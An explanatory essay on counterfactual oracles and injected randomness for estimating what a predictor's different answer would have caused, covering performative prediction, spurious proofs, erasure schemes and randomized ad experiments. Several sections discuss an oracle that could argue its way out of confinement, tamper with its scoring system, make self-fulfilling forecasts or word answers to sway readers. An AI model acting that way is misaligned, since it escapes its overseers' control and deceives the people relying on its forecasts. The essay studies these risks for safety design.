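# Using injected randomness to find out what would have happened had a predictor answered differently

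## Why is "what if I had answered otherwise?" a hard question for a deterministic predictor?

A deterministic predictor is a program whose code and input fix its output, so it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same question. Some of these programs can still use self-counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if the program's own output had been different. Injected randomness is one proposed way to answer them. The designer adds a random step so that the program occasionally gives the other answer, or no answer, and then records what happens. The idea comes up for oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), agents that learn from their own actions, and language models.

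The need is easiest to see where a forecast changes the thing it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the number when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Write p for the published probability and f(p) for the actual probability of a run once readers have seen p. In the example,

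f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the paper prints 30%, the chance of a run is about 25%, and if it prints 80%, the chance is about 82%. The printed number matches the resulting chance only at 10%, 60% and 90%.

Economists argued about such forecasts long before anyone built an AI forecaster. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate from Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that correct public prediction was impossible, to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct one exists. (The theorem needs the public's reaction to be continuous, with no sudden jumps.)

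Even if a forecaster knows that a correct forecast exists, it can't find that forecast without knowing f, including the value of f at numbers it will never print. It also needs f to work out what its reward encourages. A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward when the forecaster reports its true expectation, but this is guaranteed only if the report does not affect the outcome. With the bank-run formula and the common quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of 10% or 90% earns 0.82 on average, while announcing that a run is certain earns 0.89, because that announcement pushes the real chance up to about 95%. Nobody can foresee this problem without knowing what effect the unprinted forecasts would have.

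Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f. Heitzig also takes the reaction to every hypothetical answer as given, and lists how to estimate it as an open question, since we observe an outcome only for the report actually made.

### A supposition that breaks arithmetic

Suppose the program printed 10% this morning. What would have happened at 90%?

Most what-if questions, such as "What if the bank had opened an hour late?", describe something that didn't happen but involves no contradiction. A deterministic program runs into a contradiction when it asks what would have happened had it answered differently. Its code and input determine its output, so if it actually outputs something else, "this program, on this input, outputs 90%" is false in the same way that 7 + 5 = 13 is false. Anyone can check this by carrying out the program's steps, and no change in the outside world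 would change the result. Changing the code or the input doesn't help much, because the question is then about a different program, or about the same program on a different input.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the same oddity for any deterministic decision procedure. The agent asks what would happen if its decision function returned c, when in fact the function returns b. This also applies to a procedure that decides to flip a coin, because the decision to flip is its fixed output.

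Philosophers call this kind of supposition counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, base a theory of choice on it. Their agent imagines that its decision algorithm has a different output and that everything that depends on the output changes too, such as the guess of anyone who predicts the agent by studying the algorithm. They give no general method for doing this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the questions of exactly which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving a different output, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. The paper acknowledges that these questions may be meaningless.

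The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, criticising functional decision theory, suggests a way to avoid the impossible supposition. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that could be true or false. This seems a fair point for an agent that is unsure what kind of agent it is. It helps less for a program that has its own source code and can work out what the code does, because the code also settles whether the ordinary claim is true.

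In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate the number the program computes from the number the surrounding system releases, and ask what would follow if something set the released number to q. This question doesn't require imagining an error in the program's arithmetic, because only the released number changes. The program still needs evidence about how people respond to released numbers, though. One of their suggestions is to run small artificial experiments in which predictions do affect outcomes and add the results to the training data.

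### The 5-and-10 problem

Without experiments, a program can hold a false belief about the options it doesn't take indefinitely. The standard illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and so should take the $10.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whichever amount it takes. The agent is a short program with access to its own source code and the code of its world. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement like "if I take the $5, I get x; if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

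The culprit is the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5; if I take the 10, I get 0". Call it P.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true too.
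4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can establish this much by reasoning about its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system which can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is valid. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and the agent never takes the $10 because of the statement. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use the term "spurious counterfactual" for the wider problem, a false belief about an action that persists because the agent never takes that action. An earlier post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes a related agent that checks any proof it is given and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can then steer the agent using only valid proofs. The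 post credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem.

An agent that searches short proofs first and acts on the first informative one it finds will take the $10 here, because the honest proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that honest proofs get longer as the world gets more complicated, while spurious ones hardly do. In a world that is hard enough to predict, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

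The question is hard in logic because anything follows from a contradiction. If we add "I take the 10" to a proof that the agent takes the 5, we can prove that the 10 pays nothing, and also that it pays a million dollars.

Conditional probability fails in another way. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so if the agent is certain it won't take the 10, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent's model of itself gives an action zero probability, the action's consequences are undefined, so the agent can't compare it with other actions.

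Their remedy is to assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every possible history a probability above zero. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to secure this. The division is then defined, but its result may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left and assigns a tiny chance to a cosmic ray damaging its circuits and sending it right. When asked what would happen if it went right, the agent predicts disaster, because it has malfunctioned in every case it can imagine where it goes right. This prediction is useless, and it may be what keeps the agent going left.

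Garrabrant gives the most instructive version in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about programs, and improves them over time. It works like a betting market, in which traders who bet badly lose money and influence. Suppose one rich trader bets that taking the 10 turns out badly, and the bet is void if the agent does not take the 10. The bet moves the price, so the agent takes the 5. The bet is then void, and the trader keeps its money and does the same the next day. One reader suggested making the market assign every action at least some minimum probability. The reply was that the trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes actually took the 10, whatever probability the market gave it.

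### Making the alternative happen

That reply is the basic argument for injected randomness, which tests beliefs that would otherwise survive because nothing tests them. For an oracle, the test can be a random event that hides the answer. An agent can use ε-exploration, which means taking a randomly chosen action with a small probability ε, regardless of which action the agent estimates is best.

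Statisticians have a standard account of what such a test measures. Take a large number of cases, say many banks on many mornings. For each case and each possible answer a, let Y(a) be what would follow if the answer were a. These are the potential outcomes. Only one of them is ever seen in a given case, namely the one for the answer actually published, and the rest stay unknown however long anyone waits. Random assignment doesn't recover them one by one. It recovers their averages, on two conditions:

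- **Positivity:** every alternative of interest has a probability above zero.
- **Independence:** the random draw is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome.

Write A for the answer that the draw assigns, Y for the outcome that follows, and E for an average. Then

E[Y | A = a] = E[Y(a) | A = a], because in the cases assigned a, the outcome seen is Y(a);

E[Y(a) | A = a] = E[Y(a)], because A is independent of the potential outcomes.

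A researcher can compute the left side of the first line from records, and positivity keeps it from being 0/0. The right side of the second line is the answer to the what-if question, averaged over all cases, including those in which the program gave a different answer.

Suppose half of all banks are sound and half are shaky. At a sound bank, the chance of a run is 5% after a low forecast and 15% after a high one. At a shaky bank, it is 45% and 75%. Averaged over all banks, a high forecast raises the chance of a run from 25% to 45%, or 20 points. A good deterministic forecaster publishes low numbers for sound banks and high numbers for shaky ones, so runs follow 5% of its low forecasts and 75% of its high ones. The apparent effect is 70 points, most of which comes from the difference between the banks. More data of the same kind will not correct this figure, because no sound bank ever gets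 a high forecast. If a coin flip picks each forecast instead, the recorded rates settle at 25% and 45%.

Independence is the harder condition to guarantee. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that giving an agent private random bits, with a promise that the bits don't change the rest of the world, in effect gives it a causal counterfactual, meaning a view of what happens when an outside intervention changes the action but leaves alone whatever the action does not cause. The argument depends on that promise. Writing Y(a) also assumes that answer a has the same consequences however it came about, whether by a coin or by the program's ordinary reasoning.

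### Three senses of "random"

People who recommend adding randomness do not always mean the same thing by it.

**Physical chance** is the strongest sense. The whole state of the world up to now does not determine the result. Most physicists think this is true of when a radioactive atom decays.

A deterministic program produces a **pseudorandom sequence** from a starting number called the seed. The sequence passes statistical tests for randomness, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. Ordinary software mostly uses pseudorandom sequences, and so does the exploring agent in Garrabrant's post.

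**Unpredictability to a given observer** depends on what that observer knows. A coin that landed yesterday and now sits in a sealed box is unpredictable to everyone who hasn't looked, even though the outcome is already settled. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant imagines playing matching pennies against a predictor that knows its opponent's policy (the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions), including the exact probability of heads, but cannot foresee the random draw that determines the pick.

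Randomness does not guarantee unpredictability, since anyone who runs the program can predict a pseudorandom sequence with a published seed. An agent can also be unpredictable to itself without a source of randomness. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making an agent explore by having it take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. They hold that exploration works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat the exploratory cases separately and learn nothing from them about its ordinary ones.

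The derivation above relies on different senses of "random" at different points. Independence can hold with a pseudorandom draw, provided that nothing else affecting the outcome is correlated with the sequence. Positivity is easy to satisfy across many cases, because a pseudorandom sequence selects each answer in some of them. But in a single case with a known seed, the unchosen answer again has probability zero, which is the original problem with a deterministic predictor.

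Any use of injected randomness to answer a self-counterfactual therefore has to face three questions:

1. Is the alternative now possible, or has the program merely acquired one more input that fixes its answer?
2. Does anyone observe the alternative under the right conditions, with positivity and independence both holding and with people reacting as they would to an ordinary answer?
3. Does the observation answer the original question, about what this program's own different answer would have led to in this case?

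## How does randomly hiding an answer show what happens when nobody reads it?

Randomly hiding a forecaster's answer can show what happens when readers get no number, but not what would have happened if the forecaster had printed 90% instead of 10%. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea to design the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when a random event has hidden its answer from everyone.

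Their main concern was safety. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer to any question. If the designers always switch the oracle off before anyone sees the answer, it gains nothing from trying to escape or from being accurate, so its answers are useless. Random erasure lets the designers reward accuracy without rewarding influence.

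The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone asks the oracle for F, a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, happens. Its probability is small, and the oracle has to answer without knowing the result.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
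5. If E does not happen, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read o.

So people read most of the answers, and the system scores only the ones they don't read. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends entirely on how the unread ones are scored, which limits what anyone can usefully ask. The question "will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if, whenever an answer is erased, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system.

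### Why the best answer is the unread outcome

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Since E now stands for the erasure event, write 𝔼 for an average. The reward is zero whenever E does not happen, so

𝔼(R) = P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E).

The random draw fixes P(E), the probability of erasure, and the answer doesn't change it. The oracle therefore does best by maximising its average score in the erased cases alone.

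Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of scoring rules,

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o),

where g is any smooth, strictly convex function (its graph curves upwards like a bowl) and g′ is its slope. Let m be 𝔼(F | E), the average value of F when an erasure happens. The average score in the erased cases is then

g(o) + (m − o) g′(o).

This is the height at m of the tangent line to the curve g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so this height is below g(m) unless o = m. The best answer is therefore o = 𝔼(F | E). With g(o) = o², the rule amounts to penalising the squared error (F − o)².

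The argument requires that m not change with o, that is, 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o. This holds because nobody reads o in an erased case, so o cannot affect F. In the bank-run example, by contrast, the published forecast affected the outcome.

The design needs both positivity and independence. If P(E) were zero, the oracle would never receive a reward. If its answer could change the chance of an erasure, the oracle could use that to raise its expected reward. For example, squared-error scores are never above zero, so an oracle scored this way would gain by avoiding erasure, which leaves it with a reward of zero.

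The oracle learns one potential outcome, the one in which readers see nothing. In the bank-run example, this would be the chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast, which the function f(p) doesn't include.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a problem in which public forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. The oracle forecasts the profits of fictional companies numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the public sees it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a company's identity as input, predicts that company's profit, and learns only from cases where its forecast was erased.

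Take company 20, whose unread profit is 6. The trained oracle forecasts 6. If an erasure happens, the profit is 6 and the forecast is exactly right. If investors read the forecast, the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Announcing 7.8 instead would not fix this, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. A forecast o that comes true when announced has to satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5.

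In the experiment, the squared error falls to zero on erased answers but not on read ones. The paper doesn't calculate where the error on read answers settles, but it follows from the formula. If a company's unread profit is u, the oracle forecasts u and the announced profit is 1.3u, so the squared error is (0.3u)², or 0.09u². Over the 26 companies, u runs from 0 to 25, and the average of u² is 212.5. If people ask about every company equally often, the squared error on read answers settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training won't reduce it, because the oracle is already giving the answer it is rewarded for.

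If the oracle publishes all 26 forecasts, however, every profit comes out at 1.3 times what it would have been if nobody had read them, so the companies keep their order. An investor can therefore use the forecasts to tell which company will do best, but would also need to know how the market reacts to predict the actual profit.

The network can only map a company to a number, so it can't persuade anyone to release it. The experiment confirms what the network learns from the reward, but it doesn't test the claim about escape.

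### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a closely related procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Normally, developers collect and label data, train a system on it and then put the system to use. This can go wrong if the world changes until the training data no longer resemble it, or if the system picks up accidental patterns in the data that don't hold elsewhere.

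Under counterfactual oversight, training continues while the system is in use. After the system has made a decision about a case, a random draw determines whether someone will label that case and add it to the training data. Any case might turn out to be a training case, and the system can't tell which ones will. Christiano concludes that there can be no noticeable difference between training cases and other cases, so a system that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. This requires a draw that the system can't predict, since otherwise it could behave well only when it expected a grade. (Whether an oracle could predict the draw is a question for later.)

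Christiano thinks the full procedure is more than most projects need, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. He values it because it takes fairly few resources and should still work for very capable systems.

The guarantee covers how the system behaves, but not the consequences. The company oracle behaves the same way in erased and read cases, forecasting 6 for company 20 every time, but its error is zero in the erased cases and 1.8 in the read ones.

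The link between the two proposals is the subject of Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In Dai's account, an erasure simply means that the current case has been selected for training. The design then has these ingredients:

- **Supervised training:** a simple automatic comparison between the answer and the correct label produces the training signal.
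- **Independent labels:** the oracle's answer has no influence on the label. People may look at the question while producing the label, but not at the answer.
- **Online learning:** the oracle never stops learning, so it can eventually adapt when the world changes, though it may perform badly while it adapts.
- **Random selection:** the draw that picks the training cases is unpredictable to the oracle.

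If the system erases 1% of the oracle's answers and scores only those, people have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Records from before anyone used the oracle would be a much easier source of outcomes that no forecast affected, but Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* why they may not be enough. Such records contain no cases in which the oracle's forecast affected the outcome, so training on them leaves open whether the system, when it meets such a case, will predict what happens with its forecast included or without it. Erased cases come from a world where people do use the oracle, and training on them favours answering as though nobody will read the forecast, even when somebody almost certainly will.

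### Two copies of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the design's effect with arrows drawn from causes to effects. In ordinary supervised learning, the reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world, and no arrow runs from the answer to that state, so the oracle can raise its reward only by fitting its answer to the world.

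Adding an arrow from the answer to the state makes self-fulfilling prophecies possible, because the oracle can then also raise its reward by changing the world to fit its answer. In one example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system earns full reward for accuracy.

For the counterfactual oracle, the diagram contains the state of the world twice. The answer influences the actual state, as before, but not the counterfactual copy, which represents what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. The reward depends only on the answer and the copy. The oracle can still affect the actual world, but nothing that happens there changes its reward, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

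Causality researchers call such a diagram a twin network. Its two halves share all the background conditions that the answer doesn't affect, so the copy describes the same company in the same week with nobody reading the forecast. Erasure, like any random assignment, reveals only one half for each question. It shows what happens when nobody reads the answer for a random sample of questions, and the oracle has to generalise from those to the rest. Its answer for company 20 is therefore an average over cases it can't distinguish, and it can miss whatever was peculiar to this one.

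### An answer about a world the reader is not in

Heitzig objects that if the outcome depends on what readers believe, a forecast that assumes nobody reads it describes a situation its readers are not in. The oracle reports 𝔼(F | E), but people see the report only when E has not happened.

In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. With no information from the oracle, the chance of success is 40%. A counterfactual oracle would report that figure, and the chance would then fall to about 31%. If the oracle kept announcing the updated chance, its forecast would drift down towards 10%, one of only three figures, along with 80% and 90%, that would be accurate once announced.

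*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper from the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own, proposes asking how likely an event is if the AI's output has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This avoids self-fulfilling prophecies. It also fits the paper's broader requirement that every query should have only one correct answer, because a hidden goal could otherwise influence which of several correct answers the system gives. Three different answers to the founder's question would come true if announced, but there is only one probability of success if nobody reads the answer.

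The paper also notes that if the assumption contradicts the AI's training data, it has probability zero, and any answer can count as correct. Real erasures guard against this because the data then include cases in which the answer went unread. The proposal itself only has the model assume an erasure, which may or may not be enough. To deal with the effects of publication, the paper suggests having a second copy of the AI assess whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer.

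Later work in the same programme considers what happens when people do read the answer. Heitzig cites Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, as a source for the query about unread answers, but in their example they ask how probable an event would be if the system output q, for various values of q. This question covers the whole reaction function, and they call answering it accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues, who ask the same kind of question, want the system to release a number that still matches the predictor's estimate once that estimate accounts for the effect of the release. There may be several such numbers, or none. A separate program then chooses what to release by explicit criteria that people can audit, and it can also withhold the prediction.

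Heitzig's objection seems right for anyone who wants to know what will happen after they read the forecast. But the unread outcome is still useful, because people deciding whether to intervene often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. This is one reason withheld predictions matter in medicine.

Heitzig's own proposal also uses the unread outcome. In it, the oracle reports a set of values instead of a single number, and any acceptable set must contain the outcome that follows when the oracle gives no answer. If the set is an interval, then under some simplifying assumptions it runs from that outcome to the value that repeated announcement and correction would eventually reach. For company 20, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5. Someone still has to find the 6, and random erasure is one way to measure it if a hidden answer affects people the same way as an open refusal to answer,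 which isn't guaranteed.

### Other ways the forecast can reach people

An erasure hides one answer, but other forecasts may still influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If E₁ is the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's, the first oracle gets the most reward by reporting 𝔼(F | E₁), which includes any influence from the second oracle. The people asking wanted 𝔼(F | E₁ and E₂), the expected outcome when neither answer has any influence.

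Rubi and Johannes describe how this could happen between companies. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but expects people to see the other one. The two forecasts are in equilibrium only if they come true when announced, so the oracles end up searching for the self-fulfilling answer that the design was supposed to avoid.

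The company example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of company 20, a separate draw erases each answer with probability ε, and any forecast that investors see affects the profit as before. When one oracle's answer is erased, investors still see the other's with probability 1 − ε. If both oracles give the same forecast o, it has to satisfy

o = 6ε + (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6o).

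Solving this for several erasure rates gives the following forecasts (the calculation is not from Rubi and Johannes):

| How the answers are erased | Forecast from both oracles |
|---|---|
| Separate draws, 1% each | 10.4 |
| Separate draws, 10% each | 9.5 |
| Separate draws, 50% each | 7.3 |
| One shared draw, at any rate | 6.0 |

At low erasure rates, both oracles forecast almost exactly 10.5, the self-consistent value. Each is following its rules and making the best possible forecast for the cases in which it is rewarded.

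A commenter on Dai's post notes that the problem arises when the operators don't coordinate on the same random draw. Coordinating should be easy inside one organisation. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a single oracle answer many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores. Coordinating looks much harder for competing companies, which would have to agree on a shared draw and all go without an answer whenever it triggered an erasure.

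A single oracle can run into the same problem. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to reword a question and ask it again after an erasure, because they want all their questions answered. The scoring system then records an outcome from a world where people did learn the forecast. Answers to related questions can also reveal the erased forecast, since anyone who has seen the forecasts for companies 19 and 21 can guess the one for company 20.

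People may also notice the erasure itself. Suppose investors are used to a weekly forecast, and one week it doesn't appear. If they take its absence as bad news and the profit drops from 6 to 5.4, the oracle learns to forecast 5.4. This is still the correct value of 𝔼(F | E), but it applies when investors expect a forecast and don't get one, not when they never expected one. To prevent this, the operators could keep secret which questions they ask, or withhold answers so often that people stop drawing conclusions from a missing one. But withholding more answers also makes the oracle less useful.

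Rubi and Johannes consider other ways of defining the unread case:

- **The oracle does not exist.** People in that world would still want an answer, and would have a reason to build another oracle.
- **No oracle can exist.** Nobody could build a replacement, but the world would be so different from ours that some forecasts about it would be of little use. No random draw could produce such a world for training, either.
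- **A simpler system answers instead, using fixed probabilities.** The oracle then predicts what happens after people read the simpler system's answer. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one without a search for a self-fulfilling forecast.

The last option is the most practical of the three because the operators could use a random draw to sometimes publish the simple system's number instead of the oracle's. The result would still depend on which simple system they chose.

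### What the trained oracle is aiming at

The derivation shows which answer earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces a system whose only aim is to earn that reward on the current question. Getting a trained system's actual aims to match its training objective is called inner alignment, and Dai lists it among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave open.

The discussion under Dai's post compares two possible results of training. One model tries to minimise the real difference between its answer and the correct label. The other tries to minimise the error the scoring system computes, and would tamper with that system if it could. As long as neither can tamper, both give the same answers, so no number of erased cases will distinguish them.

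Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument depends on a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions this assumption in the same discussion because the scoring system is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and making it very hard to hack raises the same difficulties as keeping the oracle confined. Dai originally wrote that secure automatic scoring made reward hacking and self-confirming predictions impossible, but later added a note about no longer being fully confident in that claim.

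Even a model that aims at real accuracy might try to change the label to match its answer. The discussion therefore arrives at a stricter requirement, that the model should minimise its error while behaving as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does. One participant calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wonders whether training can produce it.

Rubi and Johannes make a similar point by asking who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. Someone who knows the fight is fictional may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could answer a question about the unread world while choosing its words for their effect on actual readers. Erasures penalise this if it makes the answer less accurate. But with an erasure rate of 1%, 99 out of every 100 distorted answers reach readers without a score, and if two answers are equally accurate,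 the reward doesn't favour the harmless one.

Much therefore depends on whether the oracle cares only about the current question, which researchers call myopia. An oracle that also values its rewards on later questions has a reason to influence readers now, even though it earns nothing for an answer that is read. Commenters on Dai's post disagree about how likely an oracle is to value later rewards. One argues that ordinary step-by-step training should remove any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for reward later. Another replies that models with longer-term aims may be easier to find through training. Rubi and Johannes think many ways of training an oracle could plausibly produce myopia by default, but they don't know how to make it more likely.

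## What has been learned by withholding or varying real predictions at random?

Erasures show only what happens without a forecast, so to learn what a different forecast would have done, someone has to publish one.

In the oracle experiment, company 20's profit is 4.2 + 0.6p once investors see a forecast of p. If a coin flip decides each quarter whether the published forecast is 4 or 8, the profit averages 6.6 after a forecast of 4 and 9.0 after a forecast of 8. Raising the forecast by 4 therefore adds 2.4, or 0.6 per unit. Subtracting 0.6 × 4 from 6.6 leaves 4.2, the part of the unread profit that remains after publication. The self-consistent forecast is then 4.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 10.5.

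However, varying the forecasts never reveals the unread profit of 6. Announcing a profit of zero leads to an actual profit of 4.2, not the 6 earned when the oracle gives no forecast. Finding that 4.2 is 70% of the unread profit also requires erasures.

The figure of 10.5 also lies outside the range of forecasts tried, and it is correct only because this reaction is linear. The bank-run formula is cubic, so it takes at least four different forecasts to determine it, and more if the outcomes are noisy.

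### Why old records are not enough

An organisation that has published forecasts for years might hope to find the public's reaction in its files. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that in general it can't if the forecaster was deterministic. Write x for what the predictor knows about a case and ŷ for its prediction. They want to know

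M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

where "do" means that something sets the prediction to ŷ from outside. A deterministic predictor gives only one ŷ for each x, so positivity fails.

In the companies example, if an oracle always announces the unread profit u, the actual profit is always 1.3u. Because the forecast p always equals u, three formulas fit this record perfectly: the true one, 0.7u + 0.6p; 1.3u, in which the forecast has no effect; and 1.3p, in which only the forecast matters.

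Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census records to which they had added a simulated effect of predictions on people's outcomes. They trained a second model to predict each outcome from the person's details and the prediction that person had received, then tested it on data from a different predictor. When they trained it on 200,000 records with predictions from a deterministic linear predictor, its estimates depended entirely on the prediction, and it did worse on the new predictor's data than a model that ignored predictions. When they added even a small amount of random noise to the original predictions, the second model did as well as one trained on the new predictor's own data.

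Because the researchers built the effect into the data, the experiment tests the method, not how real people react. It also had plenty of records. In a test with 5,000 records, the errors grew as the new predictor differed more from the old one, and the paper recommends changing a predictor gradually.

The paper gives two ways to estimate a prediction's effect without randomisation. One works if the predictor is more complicated than the relationship it is meant to capture, and the other compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Unlike randomisation, both methods assume that the prediction's effect simply adds to the effect of everything else, at least if the second method's results are to hold far from the cut-off.

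Later work mostly tries to learn only part of M. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes research by Kim and Perdomo, who assume data from a randomised predictor and learn only what a particular later use requires. The survey also calls for better tests of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses that narrower question with what it calls intervention testing.

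Real data from randomised predictions are scarce. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely record which predictions people received, and that a lender randomising its credit predictions would in effect assign interest rates at random, which regulation doesn't currently allow.

### Weighting the rare answers

Few organisations would let a fair coin choose their forecasts. They might let the predictor pick most of the time and depart from its choice occasionally. The unusual answers are then rare, and rarer for some kinds of case than for others, so a simple average of the outcomes would mislead. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. For each of n cases, let πᵢ be the probability that case i would receive answer a. The estimate of the average outcome under answer a is

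(1/n) Σ 1(Aᵢ = a) · Yᵢ / πᵢ,

where 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if case i actually received answer a and 0 otherwise. Case i contributes Yᵢ(a)/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing the rest of the time, so on average it contributes Yᵢ(a), as it would if every case had received answer a.

Go back to the sound and shaky banks, where a high forecast raises the average chance of a run from 25% to 45%. Suppose there are 1,000 banks of each kind, and the paper gives a high forecast to 10% of the sound ones and 90% of the shaky ones, chosen at random. Runs follow 15 of the 100 high forecasts for sound banks and 675 of the 900 for shaky banks, a raw rate of 69%. Weighting gives

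(15/0.1 + 675/0.9) / 2,000 = 900 / 2,000 = 45%,

which is correct. The same calculation for low forecasts turns a raw rate of 9% into the correct 25%. It works only if someone recorded the probabilities when the forecasts went out.

The price is a small effective sample. Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gives the opposite of its preferred answer with probability ε = 0.01. Only about 100 cases show what the opposite answer leads to. If the outcome follows about half the time, the standard error of the observed proportion is

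√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

so the estimate could easily be 10 percentage points out. (The weighted formula as written does slightly worse, at about 0.07, because the number of exploratory cases also varies by chance. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by n removes most of that.) Getting the error down to 0.01 would take 250,000 questions. And these figures are for an average over all the questions. For a type of question that makes up a tenth of them, there are 10 useful cases and the standard error is about 0.16.

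A search engine has enough traffic to run such experiments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies the advertising system of Microsoft's Bing, which predicts how likely people are to click on each ad. The system scores each ad by combining the predicted chance of a click with the advertiser's bid. An ad appears in the main column, rather than the less noticeable sidebar, only if its score clears a minimum.

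The researchers' records show why they wanted randomisation. People clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the system had predicted many clicks for the top ad, and on 6.2% of the others. But when the researchers separated pages by how popular they expected the second ad to be, it got fewer clicks in both groups when the top ad was predicted to do well (4.8% against 5.1% for unpopular second ads, and 15.6% against 18.1% for popular ones). Another, unrecorded factor could have reversed the pattern again.

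So they multiplied the minimum by a random number on each page, usually between about half and one and three-quarters, and collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate what another setting would have done, they weighted each page by how much more or less likely its random number would have been under that setting. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate set of pages where the minimum really was about 18% lower. Randomised pages showed slightly more ads in the main column than pages without randomisation, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. The experiment was therefore cheap, and the same data could be used to estimate the effects of many settings.

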